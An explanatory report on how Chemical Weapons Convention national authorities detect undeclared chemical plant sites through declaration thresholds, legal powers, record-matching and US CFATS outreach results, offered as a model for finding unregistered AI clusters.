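# Finding companies that fail to declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and AI clusters that fail to register

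## Which companies owe declarations, and why some are missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also covers civilian chemistry, because a plant that makes pesticides or solvents may also be able to make a warfare agent or one of its ingredients. Every member state must therefore send yearly reports, called declarations, on its relevant chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that inspects declared sites. Companies hold most of the information, so a government can declare only what companies tell it or what it finds out for itself. A company that owes a declaration and has not filed it, whatever the reason, is a non-declarer.

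A government that required operators to register large AI clusters would face the same difficulty. (An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task, usually in one data center.) It would have to look for the operators who didn't come forward. Chemical regulators have dealt with this problem since the 1990s.

### From the company to the OPCW

A declaration starts when the company running a factory reports its chemicals and quantities to the national authority, the government office that collects information from companies and deals with the OPCW. The national authority compiles these reports and sends them to the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. Britain's authority is part of the energy ministry and deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the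 Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). These organisations enter their figures in a secure database. The authority submitted the British figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025, within the Convention's limit of 90 days after the end of the year.

India has many more plants to cover, with about 680 declared facilities for 2023. A text about the country's Convention statute on the legal database Indian Kanoon describes the work as continuously gathering data, against deadlines, from industrial units scattered across the country.

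National law can require more than the treaty does. National Authority CWC's *Declarations*, the Indian authority's guide for companies, requires filings from units below the treaty's thresholds and from traders that manufacture nothing. Britain sets no minimum quantity for reporting chemicals listed in Schedules 2 and 3. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals, while 253 reported small quantities or trade that went only into national totals, which do not give the OPCW the organisations' names.

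A company can also be missed because its government files no declaration. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that had filed for 2024 by the end of March 2026, 76 of them by the deadline a year earlier. For 2025, 72 states filed on time. Of the Convention's 193 member states, 92 had filed nothing for 2024 a year after the deadline. Many of them presumably have no industry above the thresholds, but a missing filing doesn't show whether a government searched and found nothing or never searched.

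### What makes a plant site declarable

Companies file declarations about plant sites. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), which the organisation last revised in 2022, repeats the Convention's definition of a plant site as one or more plants in one locality, under one operational control, together with shared infrastructure such as offices, laboratories and warehouses. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building within the site and holds one or more units of equipment. A company with factories in three towns has three plant sites and must check each against the thresholds separately.

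The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and has a separate, strict regime that covers only 28 declared facilities worldwide. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more industrial use, and companies often make those on Schedule 3 in large quantities. Another category, "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), covers plant sites that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals. The table gives the declaration triggers for everything outside Schedule 1.

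| Category | Activity that counts | Quantity in a year | Years that count | Mixtures left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption in a plant | More than 1 kg | Any of the previous three, or the next | 1% or less |
| Schedule 2, rest of Part A | Same | More than 100 kg | Same | 1% or less |
| Schedule 2, Part B | Same | More than 1 tonne | Same | 30% or less |
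| Schedule 3 | Production in a plant | More than 30 tonnes | The previous or the next | 30% or less |
| OCPF, all discrete organic chemicals together | Production by synthesis, added up across the plant site | More than 200 tonnes | The previous | None |
| OCPF, a single discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis in a plant | More than 30 tonnes | The previous | None |

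The verbs in the second column have fixed meanings. Production means forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing means treating it physically, such as by purifying it or blending it into a product, without changing it into another chemical. Consumption means converting it into another chemical. Repackaging a Schedule 2 chemical does not count as processing. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical owes no plant-site declaration, although the trade is included in the national totals.

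Some triggers are easy to overlook because a company can owe a declaration for a chemical it has never bought, sold or stored. Destroying a Schedule 2 chemical in waste treatment counts as consuming it. Making a scheduled chemical counts as production even if the chemical exists only partway through a manufacturing process and never leaves the pipework, provided it is stable enough to be isolated. The OPCW handbook accepts a theoretical calculation for such intermediates, because companies may never measure them.

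A discrete organic chemical is any compound of carbon except polymers, carbon oxides, carbon sulphides, metal carbonates, and compounds of only carbon and a metal. The term covers most of industrial organic chemistry. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) for British companies list acetone, propylene glycol and potassium cyanide among their examples, although most chemists would call potassium cyanide inorganic.

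The exemption for hydrocarbons and explosives applies to whole plant sites, not to individual chemicals. A site that makes only hydrocarbons, or only explosives, owes no declaration. For example, a site that makes only toluene, a hydrocarbon, is exempt even if it makes 50,000 tonnes in a year. If it also synthesises 5 tonnes of acetone, it loses the exemption and the toluene counts, so its total is 50,005 tonnes against a threshold of 200.

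Whether a site must declare can depend on how its production is divided between plants. If one plant carries out every step of a synthesis, the company counts only the final product, but if one plant makes an intermediate and a second plant on the same site turns it into the product, the company counts both. For example, a site that makes 120 tonnes of intermediate and 110 tonnes of product in two plants must declare, because its total is 230 tonnes. If a single plant did the same chemistry, the total would be 110 tonnes and the company would not have to declare.

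### Why other chemical production facilities are the hardest to find

The OPCW (2025) listed 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 states at the end of 2024. Of these, 4,617 (84 percent) were OCPFs, 457 were Schedule 2 facilities and 400 were Schedule 3 facilities. The organisation's April 2026 note updates which states have filed but gives no new count of facilities.

Under the American rules, which vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* reproduces, the aim of declaring these plants is to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or their precursors. That capability depends on equipment and skill, and may not be apparent from the product a plant sells.

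An authority looking for users of a Schedule 2 chemical can start with the chemical's name. Most scheduled chemicals have registry numbers, and the OPCW publishes a searchable database of them, so an official can ask who sells and buys a given substance. No such list exists for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), because their chemicals include anything that fits the definition. The official must go through the country's factories and ask what each one makes and how. Trade reports give little help, since the yearly import and export totals cover only Schedules 2 and 3.

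Whether a company owes a declaration can depend on how it makes its product. British guidance treats ethanol as declarable when a company synthesises it, for instance from ethene, but not when it comes from fermentation. A business directory that lists "ethanol producers" would mix the two. A pesticide company may synthesise its active ingredient or buy and blend it, and only the synthesis counts. A polymer maker may look exempt but still owe a declaration because it produces the monomer, the polymer's building block, on site.

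The owner of a firm that makes acetone or a fatty acid for soap has little reason to think about declarations. The firm handles nothing that resembles a weapon, its customers do not ask about the Convention, and its managers may never have heard of it. Output also rises above and falls below the declaration thresholds from year to year, so a site that owed nothing last year may owe a declaration this year without having changed its products.

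National counts give some sense of how uncertain the totals are. India declared 360 OCPFs for 2007 and 532 for 2010, an increase of almost half, but took until 2023 to reach 602. New factories and better searching may each explain part of the early jump, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. In Britain, the number of organisations declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. Closures could explain the decline, but so could companies dropping out of the system unnoticed.

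### Who looks for undeclared sites

Regular international inspections do not fill this gap, because the OPCW picks the industrial sites it visits from the facilities that states have declared. A plant missing from the declarations cannot be selected, however large it is. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which reproduces an OPCW background paper for student delegates, describes regular inspections as visits to declared sites to verify that their declarations are accurate.

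Even a declared plant may not be open to inspection. India's National Authority CWC notes that inspection thresholds are higher than declaration thresholds, ten times as high for Schedule 2, and that an OCPF becomes open to inspection only above 200 tonnes. Worldwide, 5,072 of the 5,502 declarable facilities were subject to inspection at the end of 2024. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year. Of these, 137 were at OCPFs, about 3 percent of the OCPFs open to inspection.

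The Convention allows challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to any facility or location, declared or not. A member state has to request one, and in 2024 none did. Requesting one means accusing another government of cheating, a serious diplomatic step that would be out of proportion to a solvent maker's failure to file a declaration.

This arrangement also makes unnecessary declarations easier to discover than missing ones. An inspector may eventually visit a site that a company did not need to declare and discover the mistake, as happened at three OCPFs in 2024, but no inspector comes when a company wrongly concludes that it owes nothing. The OPCW handbook therefore contains much more about unnecessary OCPF declarations than about missing ones, but this does not mean that missing ones are rare. The state is responsible for finding them, and in practice its national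 authority does this work.

### Four kinds of non-declarer

Companies fail to declare because they do not know they have to, misunderstand the rules, are careless, or are hiding. It is not known how common each reason is, since an authority usually learns a company's reason only after finding the company. The reason matters because a letter that prompts an unaware company to declare will only warn one that is determined to hide.

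Unaware companies don't realize that the treaty applies to their business, and the usual procedures tend to miss them. In Britain, the authority serves a company with a legal notice and directs it to an electronic form with the site's name and address already filled in. This works well for companies the authority knows about, but it doesn't reach the others. According to the OPCW handbook, states sometimes identify Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites only after several years of operation. The chemicals at those sites are on a published list, so sites with unlisted chemicals are probably identified late more often.

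A mistaken company knows about the Convention but wrongly concludes that it is exempt. The handbook records one such error, in which a company treats chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine as a separate class and leaves them out of the 200-tonne total. For example, a site might make 150 tonnes of acetone and 25 tonnes each of three fluorine compounds. No fluorine compound reaches 30 tonnes and the acetone does not reach 200, so the company files nothing. The correct total is 225 tonnes, which makes the site declarable.

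National authorities have misread the hydrocarbon rule too, and their mistakes can spread to every firm that takes their advice. Official texts also differ on mixtures that contain little of a discrete organic chemical. According to the handbook, which is not binding, the Convention does not exempt them. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero applies a threshold of 5 percent and asks companies with weaker mixtures to contact it. A site that makes 10,000 tonnes of a 3 percent mixture has made 300 tonnes of the chemical, which it must declare under the handbook's reading but possibly not under the British one.

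Carelessness is easier to detect if the company has declared before, because the authority can compare this year's filings with last year's and ask about the gaps. British law makes it an offence to miss the deadline in the notice without reasonable excuse. Each gap still needs to be checked individually. Staff at some plant sites have failed to tell their national authority that production had fallen below the threshold, and several states have not told the OPCW about Schedule 2 and 3 sites that had stopped or scaled down. In those cases the Secretariat could not tell a site that no longer owed a declaration from one that someone had forgotten to declare.

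A company may deliberately hide its activity to keep inspectors away from a trade secret, or because it is making something forbidden. It can understate its tonnage or describe its synthesis as blending, and it will repeat the same story in a questionnaire, so the authority needs evidence that the company does not control. Sometimes the state itself hides the activity, and then a national authority is no safeguard. Syria amended its initial chemical weapons declaration 20 times under questioning by the OPCW, adding five weapons sites that it had left out, of which one was a production facility and four were research and development facilities. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised about Syria's declarations remained open.

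## Giving the authority legal power to ask and to search

The Convention binds governments, so a solvent maker that ignores an official's letter breaks no rule unless national law obliges it to reply. A national authority therefore needs legal powers before it can look for companies that fail to declare. The treaty requires each state to adopt the necessary measures but lets it choose the method. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a paper for a regional seminar in Beijing, compared the methods in use and found that most states had authorised an agency to collect what it needed by whatever means it thought fit, while a few required permits.

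National laws follow three designs. The law can require a company above a threshold to report without being asked, to answer when the authority sends a notice, or to obtain a permit or register before it operates. Countries can combine these designs, as Britain, New Zealand and Australia do. The choice largely determines who has to notice that the treaty covers a particular plant.

### Reporting unasked

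Britain's *Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996* applied to any operator whose plant site had passed the threshold for discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. The operator had to send the authority its name and the address of each plant site in writing by 15 January, and report any later change of address within 14 days. Ministers altered the thresholds and the procedure in 2004, but operators must still identify themselves to the authority. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* says that the law requires companies to declare, and that they must register first.

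Under this design the company has to learn that the rule exists, work out which of its chemicals count and add up the tonnage. The government has little to do beyond publishing the rule and processing the filings it receives. Counting filings understates the work for industry, because a firm just below the threshold has to do the same sums to find out that it is exempt.

The design misses companies that are unaware of the rule or misread it, and the wording of the law can make this worse. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996*, in its 2012 reprint, places the duty on anyone who produces or uses "toxic chemicals or their precursors" covered by Parts VI to IX of the Convention's Verification Annex. Part IX covers OCPFs, so the owner of an acetone plant would have to look up a treaty annex to learn that a law about toxic chemicals might apply. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act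 1996* partly addresses this problem by letting ministers order whole classes of company to identify themselves and requiring them to publicise the order in a way likely to reach the companies affected.

The authority also cannot tell from silence alone whether a company checked its output and found itself exempt or never checked.

### Answering a notice

A notice is a letter that the recipient has a legal duty to answer. In New Zealand, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade can send one to any person who seems able to give information relevant to a declaration, and can demand documents as well as answers. Tanzman and Kellman used New Zealand as their example of this design and put Canada, Germany, Norway and Britain in the same group. But New Zealand also imposes a duty to report without being asked, and British companies must identify themselves as well as answer notices.

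This puts the burden on the authority, which must decide whom to ask, keep the addresses current and chase replies. Firms with nothing to declare have to answer too, but their answers are useful. If a company replies that it makes 90 tonnes a year, officials know that it has considered the question, and they can hold it accountable for that figure later.

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* contains two powers to demand information by notice. One requires grounds to suspect that the recipient is committing or has committed an offence. The other requires only reasonable cause to believe that the information is or will be needed for the Convention's purposes. An authority surveying an industry needs the second, broader power because it doesn't suspect any particular firm. With only the first, it could not question the owner of a plant that merely resembles others that declare. New Zealand's wording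 also isn't limited to plant operators, so it appears to allow questions to a plant's suppliers and customers.

Some clauses help with companies that are discovered late. British ministers can order a company to keep records, and they can ask about events from before the Act came into force. In New Zealand, a person cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer would be incriminating, so someone who has failed to file for ten years can't use that failure as a reason to stay silent. But prosecutors cannot use the answer in a criminal case against that person, except to prove perjury.

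Notices reach only the companies on the mailing list, which is likely to omit new factories and old ones that have changed their products. If a country relies on notices alone, a firm that never receives one breaks no reporting law by not reporting, however much of a chemical it makes. This is a good reason to keep a law that requires companies to report without being asked, in addition to the power to send notices, even if few companies know about that law.

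### Permits and registration

In Australia, a facility needs a permit to handle any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical, or more than a set quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, according to *Australian legal obligations*, a page from the country's foreign ministry, DFAT. The operator must apply at least 21 days before starting. Permits are free, can run for one year, and can be renewed. Because they expire, officials can ask about any permit that its holder fails to renew.

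Japan had a similar system in 2000. Manufacturers with permits kept a diary of specified chemicals and gave it to the trade ministry by set dates. South Africa required anyone in control of activities involving controlled goods to register with a national non-proliferation council and make declarations to it. Registration alone is a lighter requirement than a permit, because it puts a name and address on a list without an official having to approve the activity.

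Under a permit system, the operator still has to find out that it needs a permit, and has to do so before production begins. The authority also has to examine each application, which can be expensive. Britain licenses only Schedule 1 chemicals. Officials and scientists from the government's defence laboratory visit every applicant, and a police adviser reviews security. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued these licences to 11 organisations in 2025. Licensing all of the roughly 350 organisations it deals with each year in the same way would require about thirty times as many visits.

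This may be why Australia doesn't require permits for OCPFs. They file a simpler annual notification instead, under a separate division of the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (1994), although DFAT thinks the OCPF provisions probably affect Australian industry more widely than any other part of the Convention. Permits would also be hard to time, because an owner can't always tell in January whether the year's output will pass the threshold. In Singapore, however, the licensing section of the Law Revision Commission's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2000), in the version in force from March 2012, covers discrete organic chemicals as well as scheduled ones.

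Tanzman and Kellman concede that permits can be "bureaucratically complex and even onerous" but think they help to identify the facilities that must report. That seems right only where somebody checks for the permit. A soap maker that has never heard of the Convention won't know it needs a permit, and will operate without one until a supplier, a customs officer or another regulator asks to see it. Such checks are feasible for a listed chemical, and the British application form has a field for the supplier's name, so officials can look at that firm too. But nobody has a reason to ask for a permit for acetone. Permits therefore work best for the plants that are already easiest to find, and a company that wants to hide will not apply.

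### Access to other agencies' records

Other government offices already hold records on many factories, but they often can't share them because the law under which they collected the records limits who may see them. Chemical weapons laws have similar limits. New Zealand's Act requires everyone to keep confidential what they learn under it about another person's affairs. Without that person's consent, they may disclose it only to meet the country's obligations under the Convention, enforce the Act or deal with a public safety emergency. In 2000, German law allowed authorities to use such data only for the purpose for which they had received it.

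If an environmental statute contains a similar clause, an official who sends the chemical weapons authority a list of factories that hold permits might be committing an offence. An informal agreement between the two offices cannot override the statute, so the legislature has to write an exception. Finland had done so by 2000, when a decree gave its national authority the right to obtain from other authorities the information necessary for supervision. With such a right, the authority does not have to persuade each office to cooperate.

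In 2000 Sweden reduced the need for transfers by slightly adjusting the scope of its existing controls on chemical products that endanger health or the environment, so that they also supplied the Schedule 2 and 3 data it needed. Companies could then report through a system they already knew. This approach suits chemicals that another law already regulates as hazardous, but it helps less with OCPFs, because many of their products are not regulated that way.

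An authority needs access to whole registers to find companies it has never heard of. A right to ask about a named company only lets it check a suspicion. A power to obtain data "necessary for supervision" leaves room for dispute, because the office holding a register could object that records on thousands of firms with no duty to declare or register are not necessary. A statute that names the registers and lets the authority copy them in full would avoid that dispute.

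Goodwill from other ministries is a poor substitute for the legal power to obtain information. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that a number of states lack complete information even about their own laws on the Convention, and that ministries may not tell the national authority when those laws change. Ministries that don't report changes in the law are unlikely to volunteer company records.

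### Protecting trade secrets

Some companies know they owe a declaration but hesitate to file it for fear of exposing business secrets. Chemical firms compete on small refinements in their processes, and Tanzman and Kellman point out that the information gathered for declarations may involve production methods or customer lists. An official could leak this information by accident, or a freedom of information law could force the government to publish it, unless the law exempts business secrets.

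The two authors treat legal protection for confidential information as an incentive to file, as well as a courtesy to industry, because it makes filing less risky. They suggest that companies mark what is confidential and that the government send the OPCW no more than the treaty requires. The authority would keep a record of everyone it gave the information to. If it wanted to release something marked confidential, the company could object first and perhaps appeal to a court. They also suggest a trial submission to test whether a company's report protects its secrets before the real one is due.

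In New Zealand, breaking the promise of secrecy carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report. Britain assures companies in its guidance that national and OPCW confidentiality agreements cover what they declare. Tanzman and Kellman give no figures on whether filing improved where protection was stronger, so it is unclear how much such promises achieve. They can influence only companies that know they have to report, and those that don't know may well be more numerous.

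Secrecy also conflicts with data-sharing. A manufacturer may accept that inspectors in The Hague will see its output but not want the tax office to see it. One way to reconcile the two is to let the authority receive records freely but restrict what it can share.

### How many states have the necessary law

At the end of July 2025, 118 of the Convention's 193 member states had a full declaration regime for OCPFs and another 15 had a partial one, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The other 60 had none on record. The table shows how the counts have changed since 2013, with partial measures in brackets.

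| Measure in national law | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration regime for OCPFs | 96 (16) | 113 (17) | 118 (15) |
| Reporting on Schedule 2 production, processing and consumption | 95 (17) | 114 (15) | 118 (13) |
| Reporting on Schedule 3 production | 95 (18) | 115 (13) | 119 (11) |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 (2) | 126 (9) | 127 (9) |
| Initial declarations of industrial facilities | 177 (4) | 160 (7) | 159 (8) |

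The last row, which covers the declarations a state owes when it joins, fell by 18 states. Governments or the OPCW's Secretariat probably revised earlier answers, since the system relies largely on what states report about themselves. It is unlikely that 18 states repealed their laws. In 2025, 136 states replied to the OPCW's request for an update, and the Secretariat generally kept the previous entry for the others. Some replies described less complete laws than the same governments had reported before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The Secretariat does query inconsistencies, and 159 states have sent it the text of at least some of their measures.

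Even an accurate entry covers only a state's legislation. A state gets full marks for OCPFs if its legislation enables it to supply the information that the treaty requires. The entry does not show whether the authority has the staff to send notices, or has ever found a plant that failed to declare. Only 101 states had filed a declaration for 2024 by the end of March 2026, so at least 17 of the 118 had not.

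National laws also go out of date. Changes to Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020, and five years later only 82 states were known to have put them into national law. Some statutes copy out the Convention's list instead of referring to it, and these may need amending each time the list changes. Where the old copy is still in force, a company that makes a newly listed chemical may have no duty under national law to report it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

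Some of the 118 states have adopted OCPF rules without reporting any declarable facilities, while other states have declarable facilities but have not reported any rules for them. Governments without adequate legislation give reasons including more pressing business, elections and a shortage of people who can draft it. The OPCW expects a declaration regime for OCPFs only from states with declarable industry, so a government that believes it has none can go without the law it would need to check.

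## Building a list of candidates from existing records

Once the law lets a national authority copy other offices' records, officials have to decide which ones to copy and how to use them. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a checklist for national authorities, advises them to "use all available data to identify declarable activities", but it does not name the data or give a procedure. In 2000, Tanzman and Kellman told governments to consider how to get every relevant facility to report, but they did not describe a method either.

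Similar searches by other regulators suggest a method. Officials collect lists of businesses that might make chemicals, merge entries for the same plant, remove plants that have already declared, and estimate whether each remaining plant passes a threshold. The result is a candidate list of companies that may owe a declaration and that the authority needs to check.

Finding undeclared chemical plants requires several lists because no office has a reason to keep a register of everyone who synthesises more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year. Each office keeps its records for a different purpose, such as collecting fees or preventing fires, and that purpose largely determines which plants are missing from them.

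### What the records contain

The membership list of the chemical industry's trade association is usually the quickest to get, and it gives companies' names and often the type of product they make. Large, established firms are more likely both to join and to have declared already, so the list tends to contain the companies that an investigator least needs to find. Small firms often don't join, and a paper mill or food company that makes a chemical for its own use may belong to a different association. Universities are missing too, although the CWC UK National Authority collects information from them as well as from companies. Members renew each year, which keeps the list fairly current, but a firm that resigns is dropped even if its plant is still running, so old editions are worth keeping.

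Commercial directories list producers by product, so an official can look up who makes acetone, for example. They often mix manufacturers with traders. They also leave out companies that use everything they make themselves, because those companies have nothing to advertise. An entry can stay listed for years after the factory closes if nobody pays the publisher to check it.

The business register covers far more firms than either of these, including firms unaware of the Convention, but it is a poor guide to what chemistry they do. The address may be an accountant's office, and the industry code describes only a line of business and may not have been updated since the company registered. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used such codes, with other data, to pick out more than 70 industries that might include sites missing from its chemical security programme. According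 to CISA's *CFATS Outreach Implementation Plan* for the 2019 fiscal year, small and medium-sized wineries, breweries and water parks generally held too little to report. The register is more useful for identifying companies than for choosing them, because it gives each one a unique number and usually records its former names.

Governments compile chemical inventories for health or environmental reasons. These inventories give quantities of named substances, but the quantities may not be the amounts produced. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017), America's Toxics Release Inventory records releases to air, land and water and the largest amount on site at any one time. A site that never holds more than 20 tonnes of acetone could make 200 tonnes a year or 2,000, depending on how often it empties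 the tank. Inventories also have their own exemptions, may omit a chemical that exists only partway through a process, and are only as current as the last reporting round.

Environmental and safety permits are probably the best source for OCPFs. Each permit is tied to a specific site, and the application may describe the reaction, the equipment and the planned capacity. Permit records leave out plants too small to need a permit, and local offices may hold the files on paper. A permit also describes what the operator intended when it applied, and ten years later the plant may have closed or switched to another product.

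Drug and pesticide approvals identify the exact molecule, so a chemist can see whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine and is therefore subject to the lower 30-tonne threshold. But the company that holds the approval often only sells the product, and a supplier abroad may make the active ingredient. These records contain little information about firms that make intermediates for other manufacturers. An approval can also stay in force after production has moved, and it rarely gives a tonnage.

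The authority can also find candidates in its own letters to companies. The US Commerce Department office that collects American declarations processed 338 requests between 2000 and early 2006 from companies asking whether the rules applied to their chemicals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006). If an authority tells a company that it must declare and then receives no declaration, that company belongs at the top of the list. Customs records can add importers and exporters of scheduled chemicals.

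### Turning entries into plant sites

Officials should give every entry a source and a date, and keep the original wording beside any cleaned-up version so that a colleague can undo a bad match. Software can remove trivial differences by dropping endings such as "Ltd" and "plc", expanding "Rd" to "Road" and putting postcodes into one format. These steps won't link a firm's old name to the one it adopted after a takeover. Such changes are common in this industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2006 that mergers repeatedly required facilities to report new owners or names outside the usual filing periods. Officials can catch many of these cases by checking a list of former names from the business register.

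Identification numbers are more reliable than names for matching records. Chemical Facility Security News (2008), a specialist blog, pointed out that the American security programme's electronic forms collected business numbers, industry codes, environmental registration numbers and coordinates as well as names and addresses. Officials could therefore compare the filings with other government and private databases to look for sites that had probably failed to file. A national authority can prepare for the same search by asking for such numbers on its declaration forms.

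Officials then have to link companies to plant sites, because most lists name companies while declarations cover sites. The address on a list may be a head office, and two companies may share an industrial estate. Even records of the same factory can disagree. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained to congressional auditors that different employees may prepare the reports for different agencies, draw the site's boundary differently or use a corporate name that has since changed, according to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

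The authority can now remove declared sites from the list. The more serious mistake is to match an undeclared site to a declared one, because this deletes a non-declarer from the list and officials may never find out. If they miss a match instead, they write to a company that has already filed, which is annoying but soon comes to light. Automatic removal should therefore require a shared identification number or the same name at the same address, and a person should check any less certain match.

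Companies that have credibly explained why they don't have to declare can come off the list too, but only temporarily, since their output may grow. Officials also need to check what each site declared, because a site that has declared a Schedule 3 chemical may still have to declare its unscheduled ones.

For the remaining sites, officials estimate a year's output. If a permit gives the plant's capacity, they multiply it by the share the plant probably uses. If it gives only the size of the reactor, they multiply the yield of a batch by the number of batches, so a reactor that yields 2 tonnes per batch and runs 150 times a year makes 300 tonnes. If an inventory gives only the amount in storage, they have to guess how often the stock turns over, so the estimate is rough. Each estimate should have a low and a high figure. For the 200-tonne threshold, officials add up the site's output of all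 the organic chemicals that count.

A site belongs near the top of the list if even the low estimate exceeds the threshold and a record shows that the company synthesises the chemical instead of buying it. If the threshold falls between the low and high estimates, the site should be sent a question before anyone visits. A second record should raise confidence only if it is independent of the first. For example, a directory entry copied from an association's list adds no evidence beyond the list itself.

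### An example with eight entries

Suppose an authority collects the following entries, all invented.

| Source and year | Name | Address | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association list, 2025 | Harwick Fine Chemicals Ltd | 12 King Street, Capital City | Head office |
| Environmental permit, 2019 | Harwick Chem. Limited | 4 Dock Rd, Port Ellin | Organic synthesis, capacity 900 tonnes a year |
| Environmental permit, 2023 | Harwick Fine Chem | Weir St, Easby | Solvent synthesis, capacity 500 tonnes a year |
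| Directory, 2022 | Easby Crop Science | Mill Lane, Easby | Insecticides |
| Pesticide approval, 2024 | Greenmere Agro plc | Mill Ln, Easby | Makes its own phosphorus compound; yearly sales of 160 tonnes of product at 25% strength |
| Chemical inventory, 2024 | Canal Solvents | 9 Canal Park, Tarn | Acetone, 2,000 tonnes a year |
| Safety permit, 2021 | Northern Resins | Quarry Road, Tarn | One reactor, 6 tonnes per batch |
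| Drug approval, 2023 | Pell Pharma | Station Road, Tarn | Synthesises 3 tonnes a year of one ingredient |

The company number shows that the three Harwick entries belong to one firm. The business register also shows that Easby Crop Science became Greenmere Agro in 2023, so those two entries describe the same factory. After officials remove Harwick's head office, which makes nothing, the list of eight entries has been reduced to five companies with six plant sites between them.

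Harwick has already declared its Dock Road site, so officials remove it from the list, but they have to keep the Weir Street site. If they had compared only company names, they would also have deleted Weir Street, the strongest candidate on the list.

The Weir Street plant would make 250 to 450 tonnes if it ran at 50 to 90 percent of capacity. Greenmere's output contains about 40 tonnes of the phosphorus compound (25 percent of the 160 tonnes it sells), assuming that it sells about as much as it makes. Northern Resins would make between 120 tonnes (20 batches) and 360 tonnes (60 batches), but the permit doesn't show whether the reactor makes a monomer or an exempt polymer. A phone call establishes that Canal Solvents buys all its acetone and repackages it.

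| Rank | Plant site | Estimate, tonnes | Threshold, tonnes | What officials still need to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harwick, Weir Street | 250–450 | 200 | Last year's actual output |
| 2 | Greenmere, Mill Lane | About 40 | 30 | Whether one plant makes all of it |
| 3 | Northern Resins, Quarry Road | 0–360 | 200 | What the reactor makes |
| Set aside | Pell Pharma, Station Road | 3 | 200, or 30 | Whether it makes anything else |
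| Set aside | Canal Solvents, Canal Park | 0 | 200 | Nothing for now |

This list ranks the sites by how likely each is to owe a declaration. An authority more concerned about weapons could reasonably put Greenmere first, because some phosphorus insecticides are chemically similar to nerve agents. The two lowest-ranked sites stay in the database with a review date, so that next year's search can build on this one.

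### What happened when American agencies compared lists

Measured results for this method come from a different American law, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). It required sites holding listed hazardous chemicals above set amounts to file a short report with DHS, which used the reports to find the sites most attractive to terrorists. Sites had to report chemicals they possessed, whereas OCPF declarations cover chemicals that sites make. But like the OCPF system, CFATS relied on sites to report themselves, and DHS had to look for the ones that didn't.

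In April 2013 about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing at least 14 people. The company had told other authorities in 2012 that it held 270 tons, but it had not contacted the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*. DHS could not say for certain whether this broke its reporting rule, because the duty to report depended on how the company stored the fertiliser and nobody from the department visited after the explosion.

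GAO then compared three lists of Texas sites with ammonium nitrate, two from state offices and one from DHS. Together they contained 189 sites, of which only 17 were on all three lists and 52 had filed with DHS. In Alabama, a state list and the DHS list contained 91 sites in total, with 37 on both. Overlaps like these can help to estimate how many sites are on no list. GAO could not tell how many of the sites missing from DHS's lists should have filed, because each list had its own thresholds and exemptions. When DHS compared its own records with Texas data and wrote to 106 sites, many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria.

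A larger comparison the same year used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data. DHS wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed to have missed the requirement, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) reports the outcome.

| Outcome | Facilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 | 47% |
| Said the requirement did not apply to them | 361 | 11% |
| Had not filed for other reasons | 374 | 11% |
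| Had to file as a result of the letter | 1,056 | 31% |

Almost half the letters therefore went to facilities that DHS already had in its database. The two agencies recorded different fields, so staff had compared the lists by hand in spreadsheets and missed the matches. Without those 1,571 facilities, about 59 percent of the letters would have gone to sites that had to file. Letters were also wasted on 244 of the 374 facilities in the third row because their records were outdated, for example because the owner had sold or closed the site. Another 67 said they intended to file, and 61 did not reply.

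The comparison still brought in more than 1,000 filings, in a programme that had received reports from about 37,000 facilities since 2007. By April 2015, DHS had classed only 24 of the new filers as high-risk, with 44 still under assessment, so it began to reconsider whether such comparisons were worth the effort. A chemical weapons authority would have more reason to value them, because it owes the OPCW a complete declaration and each missing site above the threshold matters, whether or not it looks dangerous.

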